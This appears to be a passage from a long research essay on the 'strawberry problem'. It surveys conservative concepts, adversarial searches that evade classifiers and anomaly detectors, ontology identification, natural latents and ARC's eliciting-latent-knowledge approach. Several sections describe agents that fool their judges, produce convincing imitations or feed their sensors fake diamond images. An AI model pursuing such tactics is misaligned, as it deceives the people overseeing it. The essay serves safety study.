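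She also pointed out that the measure could paralyse the system. Any new way of making burritos produces burritos that the old ways rarely produced. Most of these are harmless, but the measure doesn't distinguish them from the harmful ones. Repetition is another problem, since a long series of slightly unnatural burritos can be very unnatural as a whole. That matters less for Sally, who wants one strawberry.

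*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a case where the measure favours something worse than an ordinary burrito. A distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain, so all the training burritos contain extra carbon-14. The radiation has faded by the time the system makes its own burritos. No ordinary burrito matches the examples any more, so the measured unnaturalness is infinite. But scraps of tin foil got into some of the training burritos, so the system has learned that a burrito may contain metal. It can now fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon until the proportion of carbon-14 is right. Adding these burritos to the feasible set lowers its measured unnaturalness.

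Taylor asked in the comments whether burritos full of nanomachines wouldn't also be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but said that b didn't rule them out, whereas it did rule out every normal burrito. He added that perhaps he should have chosen a better example. Taylor seems to be right about this case, because her learning method never gives any burrito a probability of zero. A burrito with ordinary carbon would be unlikely but possible, and probably much more likely than one full of machines.

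Armstrong's broader point still holds. When the examples share an accidental feature, an agent may be able to match it only by doing something drastic. If every strawberry in the training examples was of a variety that is now out of season, an agent could match the examples more closely by carving and dyeing another fruit than by bringing a different variety of strawberry.

### The most likely burrito

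Christiano (2016) suggested instead that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make whatever was most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. In the number game, an agent that couldn't reuse an example would offer 7, 11 or 17, since most of its candidate concepts include them. The AI would become conservative without anyone having to define the word.

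Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the two ideas were equivalent. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness, or make something fresher than any real burrito. He conceded that it might also consider that a burrito can be too fresh. But it might instead learn to model the people who judge burritos, and then make a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain it is a burrito.

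For Sally's errand, a real strawberry fits the concept "a real strawberry" and nearly always fits "something the labeller says yes to" as well. It is therefore a better choice than the weird object unless the first concept has become very unlikely, as it did in the earlier calculation, where two mislabelled plastic strawberries cut its probability to about 2%.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) argued that designers could leave conservatism to the learner if they had a good enough judge, meaning a process that can establish whether something is a burrito. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" earns a high reward by making only those, so designers don't have to build in the narrow concept. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a machine that no one could tamper with and that recognised even poisons its makers had never heard of. Christiano thought the judge probably needs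 to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each one as the producer did. He still considered the judge the biggest open problem in his approach. Under his proposal, the difficulty in the strawberry problem lies in building a test for real strawberries rather than in giving the agent a narrow concept of one.

### What search does to learned boundaries

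Image classifiers provide some evidence on whether a learned boundary still works when something searches for inputs that fall on the wrong side of it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data with the correct labels. A commenter on Arbital's essay suggested that this training may already produce more conservative concepts.

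Defending classifiers against attack helps, but they remain much less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 186 defended classifiers published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, 98 of them averaged 87.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.4% under a standard attack. The most robust one reached 93.6% and 75.3%. On the larger ImageNet set, 30 classifiers averaged 73.1% and 46.7%. These ImageNet classifiers were also on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended ones with the same design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a further test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which one defended classifier's accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 53.1% under attack.

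A strawberry agent would search for something unlike a strawberry that its concept still accepts. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced such images by heavily altering photographs while keeping the classifier's answer the same. In a pilot, five people recognised the most heavily altered images about 8% of the time, while the classifier gave the original label every time with almost complete confidence. Adversarial training made no difference. The pilot included only 12 judgements on these images, but an independent classifier and a separate image-and-text model also failed to recognise many of the objects.

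Borji then added a check that resembles a conservative boundary. It measured how far an image's internal features, the numbers the network computes from it, lay from those of typical training images. At a threshold that would reject 5% of ordinary images, the check caught 100% of the strange ones. When he set the search to keep this distance small as well, detection fell to 0%, and the search still succeeded at least 99% of the time with changes just as large. A detector fitted to different data failed in the same way, so the search didn't need the details of the particular detector.

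*TriScore* (2026) reports similar trouble for a detector that combines several signs of an unfamiliar input. A search that ignored the detector produced images that were both misclassified and undetected in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the network. When the search accounted for the detector, this rose to between 86% and 99%. Detectors of AI-generated pictures, which perform a task close to spotting an imitation, also generally failed when *RAID* (2025) tested them against attacks designed to fool them.

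*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers tested a detector that checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the image. They searched for images that would both fool the classifier and evade the detector. As they directed more of the search toward evasion, detection collapsed, but so did the search's success at fooling the classifier, and it rarely achieved both. They tried only one search of this kind and don't claim that the detector would withstand stronger ones.

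These searches could change pixels freely, which is much easier than making a physical fruit. They usually had full access to the classifier, but an agent planning with its own concept also has full access to that concept. Borji's images fooled other networks much less often on harder image sets, so a designer could require several independent concepts to agree. That would catch an agent that searched against only one of them, though an agent could search against all of them together.

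### Odd strawberries and loopholes

An agent with a narrow concept of a strawberry will refuse some real ones. It may reject a white strawberry, or two that have grown together. For Sally this is often a small loss, because a red one will do and an unnecessary refusal is better than biting into a wax one. The loss is greater when the unusual fruit is the only one available, but the agent can then ask about it if someone is there to answer.

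A more serious worry is that the agent will find an imitation even inside a narrow boundary. The risk depends on how much the agent searches. Suppose it draws N candidates from the natural distribution and picks the one it likes best. No candidate becomes more than N times as likely as before, so the choice adds at most log₂ N bits of unnaturalness by Taylor's measure. If one candidate in a billion is wax that passes as a strawberry, an agent that picks the best of a thousand will bring back wax at most once in a million errands. A trillion candidates would include about a thousand wax ones, and the agent will choose one of them if it prefers them for some other reason, such as price. A directed search like Borji's needs far fewer attempts because it targets the exceptions.

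The Arbital essay acknowledges that powerful optimisation might find a loophole in the definition of "conservative" itself. One possible remedy is to count an object as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with whatever special property the agent seeks. The essay notes that this could backfire, because anything the agent plans is already special in that the agent planned it.

Any measure of similarity also depends on which features the agent compares. Taylor and colleagues suggest having a system find the important features of the examples and generate new objects that share them, but they warn that the feature finder may have adversarial examples too. If an agent's features don't distinguish wax from fruit, even the narrowest concept that covers its real strawberries will include a good wax one.

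## Finding the strawberry in the agent's world-model

A capable agent will probably learn to tell wax strawberries from real ones even if no one teaches it to, because wax doesn't rot, taste sweet or attract wasps. If the designer could find the part of the agent's world-model that represents real strawberries, she could define the goal in terms of that part, and labels would no longer have to convey the whole concept. Hibbard's model-based agent needs a step like this, but he left it to an algorithm he didn't describe.

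Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an agent's world-model corresponds to the thing the designer has in mind, even as the model changes. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of things and categories that a model uses to represent the world. An agent that keeps learning will revise its categories, and a goal written in the old ones may then refer to nothing, or to something else. (Whether an agent would pursue a concept that someone had located is a separate question.)

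### The diamond maximiser

The standard example uses diamonds instead of strawberries, because diamond seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond in the world is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The challenge is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Since the definition isn't in dispute, the difficulty lies in connecting it to the agent's model of the world.

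AIXI, the idealised agent that Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box, has no place in its world-model to connect a goal about strawberries. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that take its actions as input and output predictions of what it will observe. AIXI gives the most weight to short programs that have predicted well so far, regardless of how they make their predictions.

The designer knows what the program's outputs mean, because they have to match the bits that arrive from the webcam, but she knows nothing else about the program. Even if the best program contains a simulation of every atom in the room, the carbon atoms might be stored as entries in a table or as patterns spread across the whole memory, and she has no general rule for finding out which. In an extreme case, a program could predict the webcam's output by simulating a universe where a civilisation evolves and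 works out the next bits. To count the diamonds, she would then have to find the concept of diamond in the minds of the simulated people.

She can therefore give AIXI only a sensory goal, and it will put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

The designer could restrict the agent to hypotheses she can read. Suppose each one is a simulated universe of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them before they discovered the nucleus. In the code, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function is then a simple count:

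U(w) = the number of type-6 objects in w that are bound to exactly four other type-6 objects

(The agent also has to know where it is in the simulated universe and how simulated light becomes webcam data, but suppose the designer can supply both.)

In a universe of classical atoms, this agent would make diamonds. The real universe has nuclei and quantum fields, which none of the agent's hypotheses represents directly. Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits them is an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent can't express a better explanation. Under this hypothesis, the diamond on the designer's desk is only data inside the computer, so it has no value to the agent. The agent cares only about diamond in the outer universe that supposedly contains the computer, and it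 isn't obvious what that would lead it to do.

Letting the agent believe in quantum worlds wouldn't help if its utility function gave them all the same value c. If such worlds have probability p whatever the agent does, they add p × c to the expected utility of every action, so they never affect which action is best. The agent would act just as if it thought quantum worlds were impossible, in effect pursuing only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

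Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. Carrying a goal over to a new model is called utility rebinding, and no one has a general formula for it. Even here, the old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its goal describes them as things made of atoms, it may find none in a universe of quantum fields.

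The problem is also unlikely to arise from new physics. An agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about quarks, and the new representation could break the goal just as well.

One approach is to look for a restricted language of hypotheses that can still describe the real world. If models in that language contained recognisable objects, categories and causes, a program could find carbon by searching them for a structure with six of one part and six of another that can bind to four others like itself. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed. The program could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, though defining a thing by its evidence has its own problems.

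### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) was the first formal treatment of the problem. De Blanc uses "ontological crisis" to mean that an agent replaces the model in which its goal was defined. He proposes building a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. The agent then values a new state by translating it into the old model and applying the original utility function.

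φ can be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds to several old ones with different probabilities. De Blanc also builds a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions of what an action does, he wants:

T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ

Suppose we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the action's result there, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A search program adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

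He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The search program got stuck in several different places, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result, which appears below with the goal he used and, for comparison, a different one:

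| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right end if it has the original goal, as most people would expect. Under the other goal, the new middle cell gets half of the full score, which is at least a reasonable compromise.

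However, the method preserves the old model's errors. Suppose an agent's old model had only two states for Sally's bowl, "empty" and "strawberry", and its new model distinguishes fruit from wax. Wax in the bowl resembles the old "strawberry" state much more than the "empty" one, so φ would probably map both fruit and wax to "strawberry", and both would get full value even though the agent could tell them apart. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said it wasn't practical for large models.

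In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that one method is unlikely to solve ontology identification because the term covers several problems. Sometimes the agent's new model describes the same things in finer or coarser detail, as when atoms turn out to have parts. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes what a category should cover. And sometimes the thing the agent is meant to find doesn't exist, as when someone without a sister asks it to find his sister.

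Sally's errand is less exposed to changes in physics than the diamond maximiser is, since the discovery of quarks didn't change what counts as a strawberry. But a program could search for carbon by looking for atoms with six protons, and strawberries have no equivalent property. DNA isn't enough, since the plant's leaves have the same DNA as its fruit. Context matters too, since Sally's concept of a strawberry is narrower than a botanist's. The designer can recognise a strawberry, but that ability depends on her own world-model, which is just as hard to read as the agent's.

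### Wentworth's pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses the mismatch between two people's or systems' models. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, people infer "tree" and "happy" from the raw data their eyes receive. People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Sally wants the whole strawberry to be real, including the parts she'll never inspect.

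These two facts are hard to combine. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. An AI that used the person's model to help them would make bad predictions. If it used its own, better model, that model might not contain the variable the person cares about.

Suppose Sally sends the agent for a strawberry "with no chemicals in it". In her model, some strawberries have this property and others don't. The agent knows that every strawberry consists of chemicals, so its model has nothing that matches the property literally. It would have to find something close, such as the absence of pesticides, and there may be more than one candidate.

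The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. Observing people's choices won't solve it, because choices depend only on what people believe about these variables, so they don't show how people would value a difference they never noticed.

Wentworth thinks some concepts, unlike "ghost", refer to patterns in the world. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict others. He expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. If so, a person's concept of "tree" and one of the alien's categories could refer to the same pattern. The same might be true of "strawberry".

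### Why different learners might share concepts

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* supports this hope with an argument from how people learn words. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into those that contain a dog and those that don't. A learner with no preferences among these ways would need around 2^8,000,000 labelled images, but people usually need between one and five. People must therefore do nearly all of the learning before they hear the word "dog", by noticing patterns in the world that other people also notice.

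Labels would then have to do much less than in Quine's and Goodman's puzzles, because they would only have to pick out one concept from a fairly short list that the agent already has. But the argument is about people, who have similar brains and eyes, so it needs further support before it applies to an AI.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to supply it mathematically. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in its model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

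- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent. That is, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone reveals Λ. That is, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is zero or very small.

Suppose we cut a strawberry in half and let Λ be its variety. A plant breeder could identify the variety from the DNA in either half, so redundancy holds. Mediation requires that, once she knows the variety, she can learn nothing more about the right half from the left. Variety alone doesn't quite meet this condition, because the halves also share their ripeness. If Λ includes ripeness and whatever else the halves have in common, and either half reveals all of it, Λ is a natural latent. Λ leaves out details that belong to only one half, such as the position of a particular seed.

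Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose the parts are three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but one flip gives little information about it, so the bias isn't a natural latent, and neither is any other variable. With a thousand flips in two batches of 500, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, which becomes an approximate natural latent. Likewise, a person couldn't learn what strawberries are generally like from one white strawberry, but would learn nearly the same thing from either of two random heaps of a thousand.

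### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, which means it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be, if and only if hers is natural.

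If the variety can be read from either half, the halves share that information. Everything they share has to go through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain the variety. Conversely, Bob could use the entire left half or the entire right half as his latent, and Alice's latent can be a function of both choices only if each half reveals her latent.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose there are two equally common varieties, and Alice can be 99% sure of the variety from either half. Her remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. If the mediation condition holds exactly, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most twice that uncertainty about the variety, or about 0.16 bits of the original 1 bit.

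This guarantee is limited because "a function of Bob's latent" can be an extremely complicated function. If Bob's latent is a complete description of the left half, it contains the variety only in the sense that a good biologist could work it out from the description. A designer with access to AIXI's best program could face the same difficulty. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. They also assume that the agents predict the observations equally well and agree on how to divide them into parts.

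The choice of parts is especially important for imitations. If X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a cut object, either half shows whether the object is wax or fruit, so that distinction can be part of a natural latent. If they are photographs of the front and back of an uncut object, and the wax is convincing enough, neither photograph shows which it is. The redundancy condition then fails, and the theorem no longer guarantees that another agent's latents will distinguish wax from fruit. The agent may still make the distinction for other reasons, but the designer can't rely on that.

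Some people also doubt how far the idea extends. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents keeps returning to a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and is too vague about how the mathematics connects to the concept. The essay proposes testing a wider range of concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter suggested adding "chair", and worried that stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. "Strawberry" looks more like "dog" than "chair", since strawberries share a biology that any careful observer could discover, though "a strawberry that is fit for Sally to eat" is a little more like "chair".

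### Do trained networks have the concept?

Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that neural networks contain many representations that people can interpret. The strawberry problem also requires the network to represent the difference between a real object and something that resembles one. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests whether CLIP represents this difference. CLIP is a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, so that an image and a matching description get similar lists.

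They collected about 1,200 images in 16 categories, such as dogs, alligators and cars. About 700 showed look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and chance patterns that resemble the object. For each category, they averaged CLIP's numbers over the real objects and over the look-alikes, then subtracted the real average from the look-alike average. The difference is a direction in CLIP's space of numbers that leads from real things to look-alikes. To test this method on dogs, they used the average direction from the other 15 categories.

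| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compare the image with a description of a real object and one of a look-alike | 81% |
| Use the direction alone | 88% |
| Shift a description along the direction | about 95% |

Calling everything a look-alike would score about 58%. The direction works on categories that weren't used to find it, so CLIP seems to represent something fairly general about being real. It also works better than the words "real" and "looks like", which suggests that a designer can sometimes find a distinction inside a network that she can't easily bring out with words. This is encouraging for Lang and Forré's untested idea of reading human features off a model with a linear map.

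The figures are the best of several prompts and settings, so they probably overstate somewhat how well CLIP separates real objects from look-alikes. When Cohen and colleagues used CLIP to search a large collection of web images, the results often mixed the two, even with carefully chosen descriptions. The test included no fruit, and a person can easily see that a statue of an alligator isn't an alligator. A wax strawberry that fools people is much harder to tell from a real one. But CLIP is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

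A robot can miss even an obvious imitation if it lacks the right information. *PointVLA* (2025) describes a test of vision-language-action models, which use camera images and an instruction to produce a robot's movements. In a packing task, the researchers replaced a container of laundry detergent with a photograph of it on a screen. OpenVLA and DexVLA, which used only flat images, tried to pick it up, and DexVLA kept trying. PointVLA, which also receives three-dimensional data, detected that no container was there. Shape data would also expose a picture of a strawberry, but not a wax strawberry, because it has the right shape.

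### Do different networks represent things alike?

If Wentworth is right about trees, separately trained networks should arrive at similar representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that they do, and that their representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. Two papers from 2026 narrow this claim considerably.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. Their correction scrambles which item in one network is paired with which item in the other, then measures the score again. If two networks score 0.30 but scrambled pairs often reach 0.20, most of the 0.30 is not evidence that the networks are similar. After the correction, the convergence shown by several overall measures largely disappeared. The networks still matched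 in which items they placed near each other, so if one represents strawberries as close to raspberries, another tends to do so too. They matched much less in how close those items were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and depends only on which items are neighbours, while the overall measures are global and depend on numerical distances. The paper therefore added a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It joins all the items into a single tree for each network, using the shortest possible total length of links, and counts how many links the two trees share. Models agreed on this measure too, and more capable models generally agreed more. When the distances also had to match, agreement fell at both the local and global scales.

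How surprising this is depends on how closely the distances had to match. A shared link between items i and j counts with the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two networks' distances between the items, after rescaling, and τ sets the strictness. At the tolerant setting, τ = 1, a link that is 20% longer in one network still counts for 0.83. At the setting the researchers call moderate, τ = 0.01, a difference of just 1% cuts its weight to 0.37. Hardly anyone would expect two independently trained networks to match that well, so failing this test says little against shared concepts.

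A designer would still have reason to worry about the distances, because the boundary between strawberries and everything else depends on how far something can be from a typical strawberry and still count as one. Two networks might both place a wax strawberry next to a real one, yet only one might place it inside the boundary. Agreement about neighbours could even make matters worse, since a good imitation is one of a real strawberry's nearest neighbours in any network trained only on photographs.

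### Concepts that part company on engineered cases

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argued that even if "good" is a natural concept that an AI is likely to learn, so is "seems good but is actually bad". Anyone looking for "good" inside the model then has to separate it from mixtures of the two. The commenter suspected that this would be easy for "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

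For strawberries, the unwanted mixture is "a real strawberry or a convincing imitation". It classifies all ordinary fruit the same way "strawberry" does. The usual signs of a strawberry, such as its look, smell, taste and DNA, occur together in nature, so different learners can find the same concept from different evidence. An agent that makes a wax strawberry deliberately separates the look from the rest. A learner that relied on appearance would then disagree with one that relied on biology, though they would have agreed about every earlier strawberry.

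Measures of similarity between networks are averages, so such a disagreement would barely change them. If two networks choose the same neighbours for 999 images out of 1,000 and entirely different ones for a wax strawberry, their neighbour score is 0.999. An agent that searches for objects that fit its concept could still find that one exception, as Borji's search found exceptions in image classifiers.

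The designer can look for the right concept by including imitations among the labelled examples, as Cohen and colleagues did. But any wax strawberry that fools the labeller will be labelled real, which pulls the direction towards "looks real to her".

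## Real strawberries, replicas and imitations

A wax strawberry can look exactly like a real one, but the real one is red because pigment formed as it ripened, while the wax one is red because someone coloured it. An agent that makes the wax one has to know this, and the designer could try to extract that knowledge from the agent.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents as true, even when someone may have faked what the sensors show. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In ARC's standard example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The model would then predict the same images as if the diamond were safe, although its internal state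 would presumably differ.

The obvious method is to train a reporter, a second program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers for easy cases. But this method has the same labeller problem, because a reporter that predicts what a person would say after watching the footage fits those answers as well as a truthful reporter does.

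ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at the reasons for the model's predictions instead. The designer collects cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is there, and finds the normal reason the model predicts that it will appear. In a new case, she checks whether the same reason applies. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The designer doesn't need examples of theft to detect this difference.

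### Finding the glider

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) works through the idea in a very simple world. The game of life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space it reappears every four steps, one cell further right and one cell down.

Some scientists can observe this world only through two sensors, A and B, each of which reports whether a single cell is alive. B is 25 cells from A along a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B. The scientists don't know the rules and have never seen a glider, but they notice a pattern in the readings:

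- Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps.
- If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps.
- This actually happens on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often.

They guess that some object, which they call a "glider", travels from A to B. They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Christiano supposes that the model does this by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules of the game for 1,000 steps. The model's readings show the same excess of A-then-B firings, so something inside the model must produce that excess.

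To find out what, the scientists look for a heuristic argument, which estimates how often something happens by treating events as independent unless there is a reason not to. The crudest argument treats all the cells as independent. It estimates that 5% are alive after one step and about 0.75% after two, and it predicts no connection between the sensors, so it doesn't explain the excess. A better argument follows a chain of events:

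1. The five cells of a glider appear by chance at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. The rules carry the glider through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

This argument implies that the pattern would appear on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the true figure but 40 times what it would be if the sensors were independent. Christiano says the argument would be easy to improve, for example by including gliders that form later.

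A commenter asked whether the scientists need to understand the argument. Christiano replied that they need access to the model's inner workings but don't have to understand the argument themselves. This would avoid the difficulty with AIXI's programs, where the designer didn't know what any part of the program stood for.

### Does the explanation cover the new case?

When the sensors next show the pattern, the scientists can check whether the events in their explanation took place inside the model. If the five cells appeared and the path was clear, a glider caused the pattern. Otherwise the sensors fired for some other reason.

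In practice, a thorough explanation would include several causes. The sensors sometimes fire in sequence by coincidence. A different small pattern, called an acorn, might grow until it set off both sensors at the right times. Someone might even build a machine to convince the scientists that they had seen a glider. If the explanation mentions all of these, it covers the false gliders as well as the real ones. Christiano therefore has the scientists try leaving causes out:

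accept a new case only if every explanation of at least 99.9% of the normal excess also covers that case

Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the excess and acorns for the other 0.01%. An explanation that covers only gliders meets the threshold without covering an acorn, so the test flags the acorn. An explanation that leaves out gliders can't meet the threshold, because acorns alone account for far too little of the excess.

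The threshold also determines how clean the training examples must be. If acorns produced 0.2% of the excess, an explanation without them would account for only 99.8% and fall short of the threshold. Every explanation that met it would have to include some acorns, so the test might accept an acorn.

Christiano originally hoped to use the simplest explanation of most of the excess, which he expected to leave out oddities such as acorns. He still thinks this works better than other ways of constraining a reporter, but he doubts that it always works.

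### The latest common cause

A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. The scientists would want to count these as gliders, but the normal explanation doesn't cover them because it starts with five cells that appear by chance. The test would flag them as anomalies, although the scientists wanted to detect gliders, not just anything unusual.

Christiano's remedy is to triangulate with the two sensors. Whatever created the glider is a cause of both firings, but the glider itself is the latest cause that they share. In the refined test, the scientists consider explanations that account for three things:

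- the normal excess of A-then-B firings;
- the fact that A fired in the new case;
- the fact that B fired in the new case.

The scientists flag the new case if any such explanation does not cover the connection between its two firings. When the glider comes from a gun, explaining why B fired requires showing that a glider passed through A and met nothing on the way to B. The explanation of the normal excess already includes the claim that such a glider will reach B, so the two explanations together cover the connection. If one glider hits A and a different one hits B, the scientists can explain each firing without the connection, so they flag the case.

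Christiano hopes this test would also accept a glider that reached B only because some machinery cleared its path. He expects it to reject one that crashed and was immediately replaced by a new glider, a case much like the thief's swap. But he isn't sure the test will work. A correlation is a fact about many cases, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to explain one in a single case.

### The verdicts on strawberries

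For strawberries, the pattern to explain is that certain observations keep occurring together: the red colour, the shape, the green stem, the seeds and the flavour. They normally do so because strawberry plants produce fruit with all the physical properties behind them, and because the fruit mostly keeps those properties on its way to the observer. Christiano raises the threshold to 99.9999% and works out what the test would conclude about five objects:

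| Object | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory imitation | Not a strawberry | It looks and tastes right without the physical properties that normally cause this |
| Atom-for-atom replica | Not a strawberry | It has those properties, but they occur together because of a copying machine |
| Fruit grown from a synthesised strawberry genome | Not a strawberry | The plant grows normally, but its genes occur together because someone sequenced and assembled them |
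| Fruit picked by a robot | Strawberry | Its properties arose in the normal way and survived the journey in the normal way |
| Fruit smashed on the way and rebuilt | Not a strawberry, though this depends on the definition | It has its properties because someone restored them |

Sally mainly needs the verdict on the imitation. That verdict holds because one can explain more than 99.9999% of ordinary strawberry observations without mentioning that people make fakes. This requires that almost none of the training examples are fakes that pass the designer's tests. Photographs alone would be unlikely to meet this standard, but examples that people had also cut open and tasted might.

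If ARC's approach succeeds, Christiano expects it to address Yudkowsky's problem directly. He expects it to work even if an AI has to run a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last surviving strawberry, and could instead use an equally complicated plan to substitute a fake that no human would detect.

Christiano first thought the verdict on the atomic replica was a bug, but later decided it was exactly right. If he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he wouldn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. This comparison seems weak for Sally's errand, because she will take any strawberry, while Christiano cares which person arrives and the owner of the vault may care which diamond is in it. Safety is a better reason to reject replicas. As Christiano notes, someone could copy only some parts of a strawberry, and Sally might not notice what was missing. An agent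 that refuses all replicas never has to judge whether a copy is good enough.

Christiano's verdicts on the glider gun and the synthesised genome are hard to reconcile. He hopes to count a glider as a glider however it came about, yet he rejects fruit from a normally grown plant because its genome has an unusual origin. Which objects pass depends largely on the observations the designer uses. Two photographs of the same fruit have its surface as their latest common cause, so a good wax fruit would pass. Redness and sweetness come from different molecules, and the latest thing that produces both is the plant, so the wax and the atomic replica fail, but the fruit from the synthesised genome seems to pass. To exclude it, the designer would have to ask why the plant's genes occur together, which its ancestors explain.

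### Inner nature or history

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a member of a natural kind, and their theories sort these objects differently.

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argues that this liquid isn't water, because "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples that people on Earth call water, even if nobody knows yet what that nature is. Saul Kripke makes a similar argument about gold and tigers in *Naming and Necessity*. Fool's gold isn't gold, because it isn't the element with atomic number 79, and an animal that looked just like a tiger but had the internal structure of a reptile wouldn't be a tiger. On this view, a wax strawberry isn't a strawberry, but an atomic replica is, because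 it has the inner structure of a strawberry.

Ruth Millikan ties biological kinds to history instead. Dogs resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors and have lived in similar conditions, not because each contains some essence of dog. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she concludes that an exact double of a person, formed by cosmic accident, would have no heart or liver, because an organ's evolutionary history gives it the function that makes it a heart.

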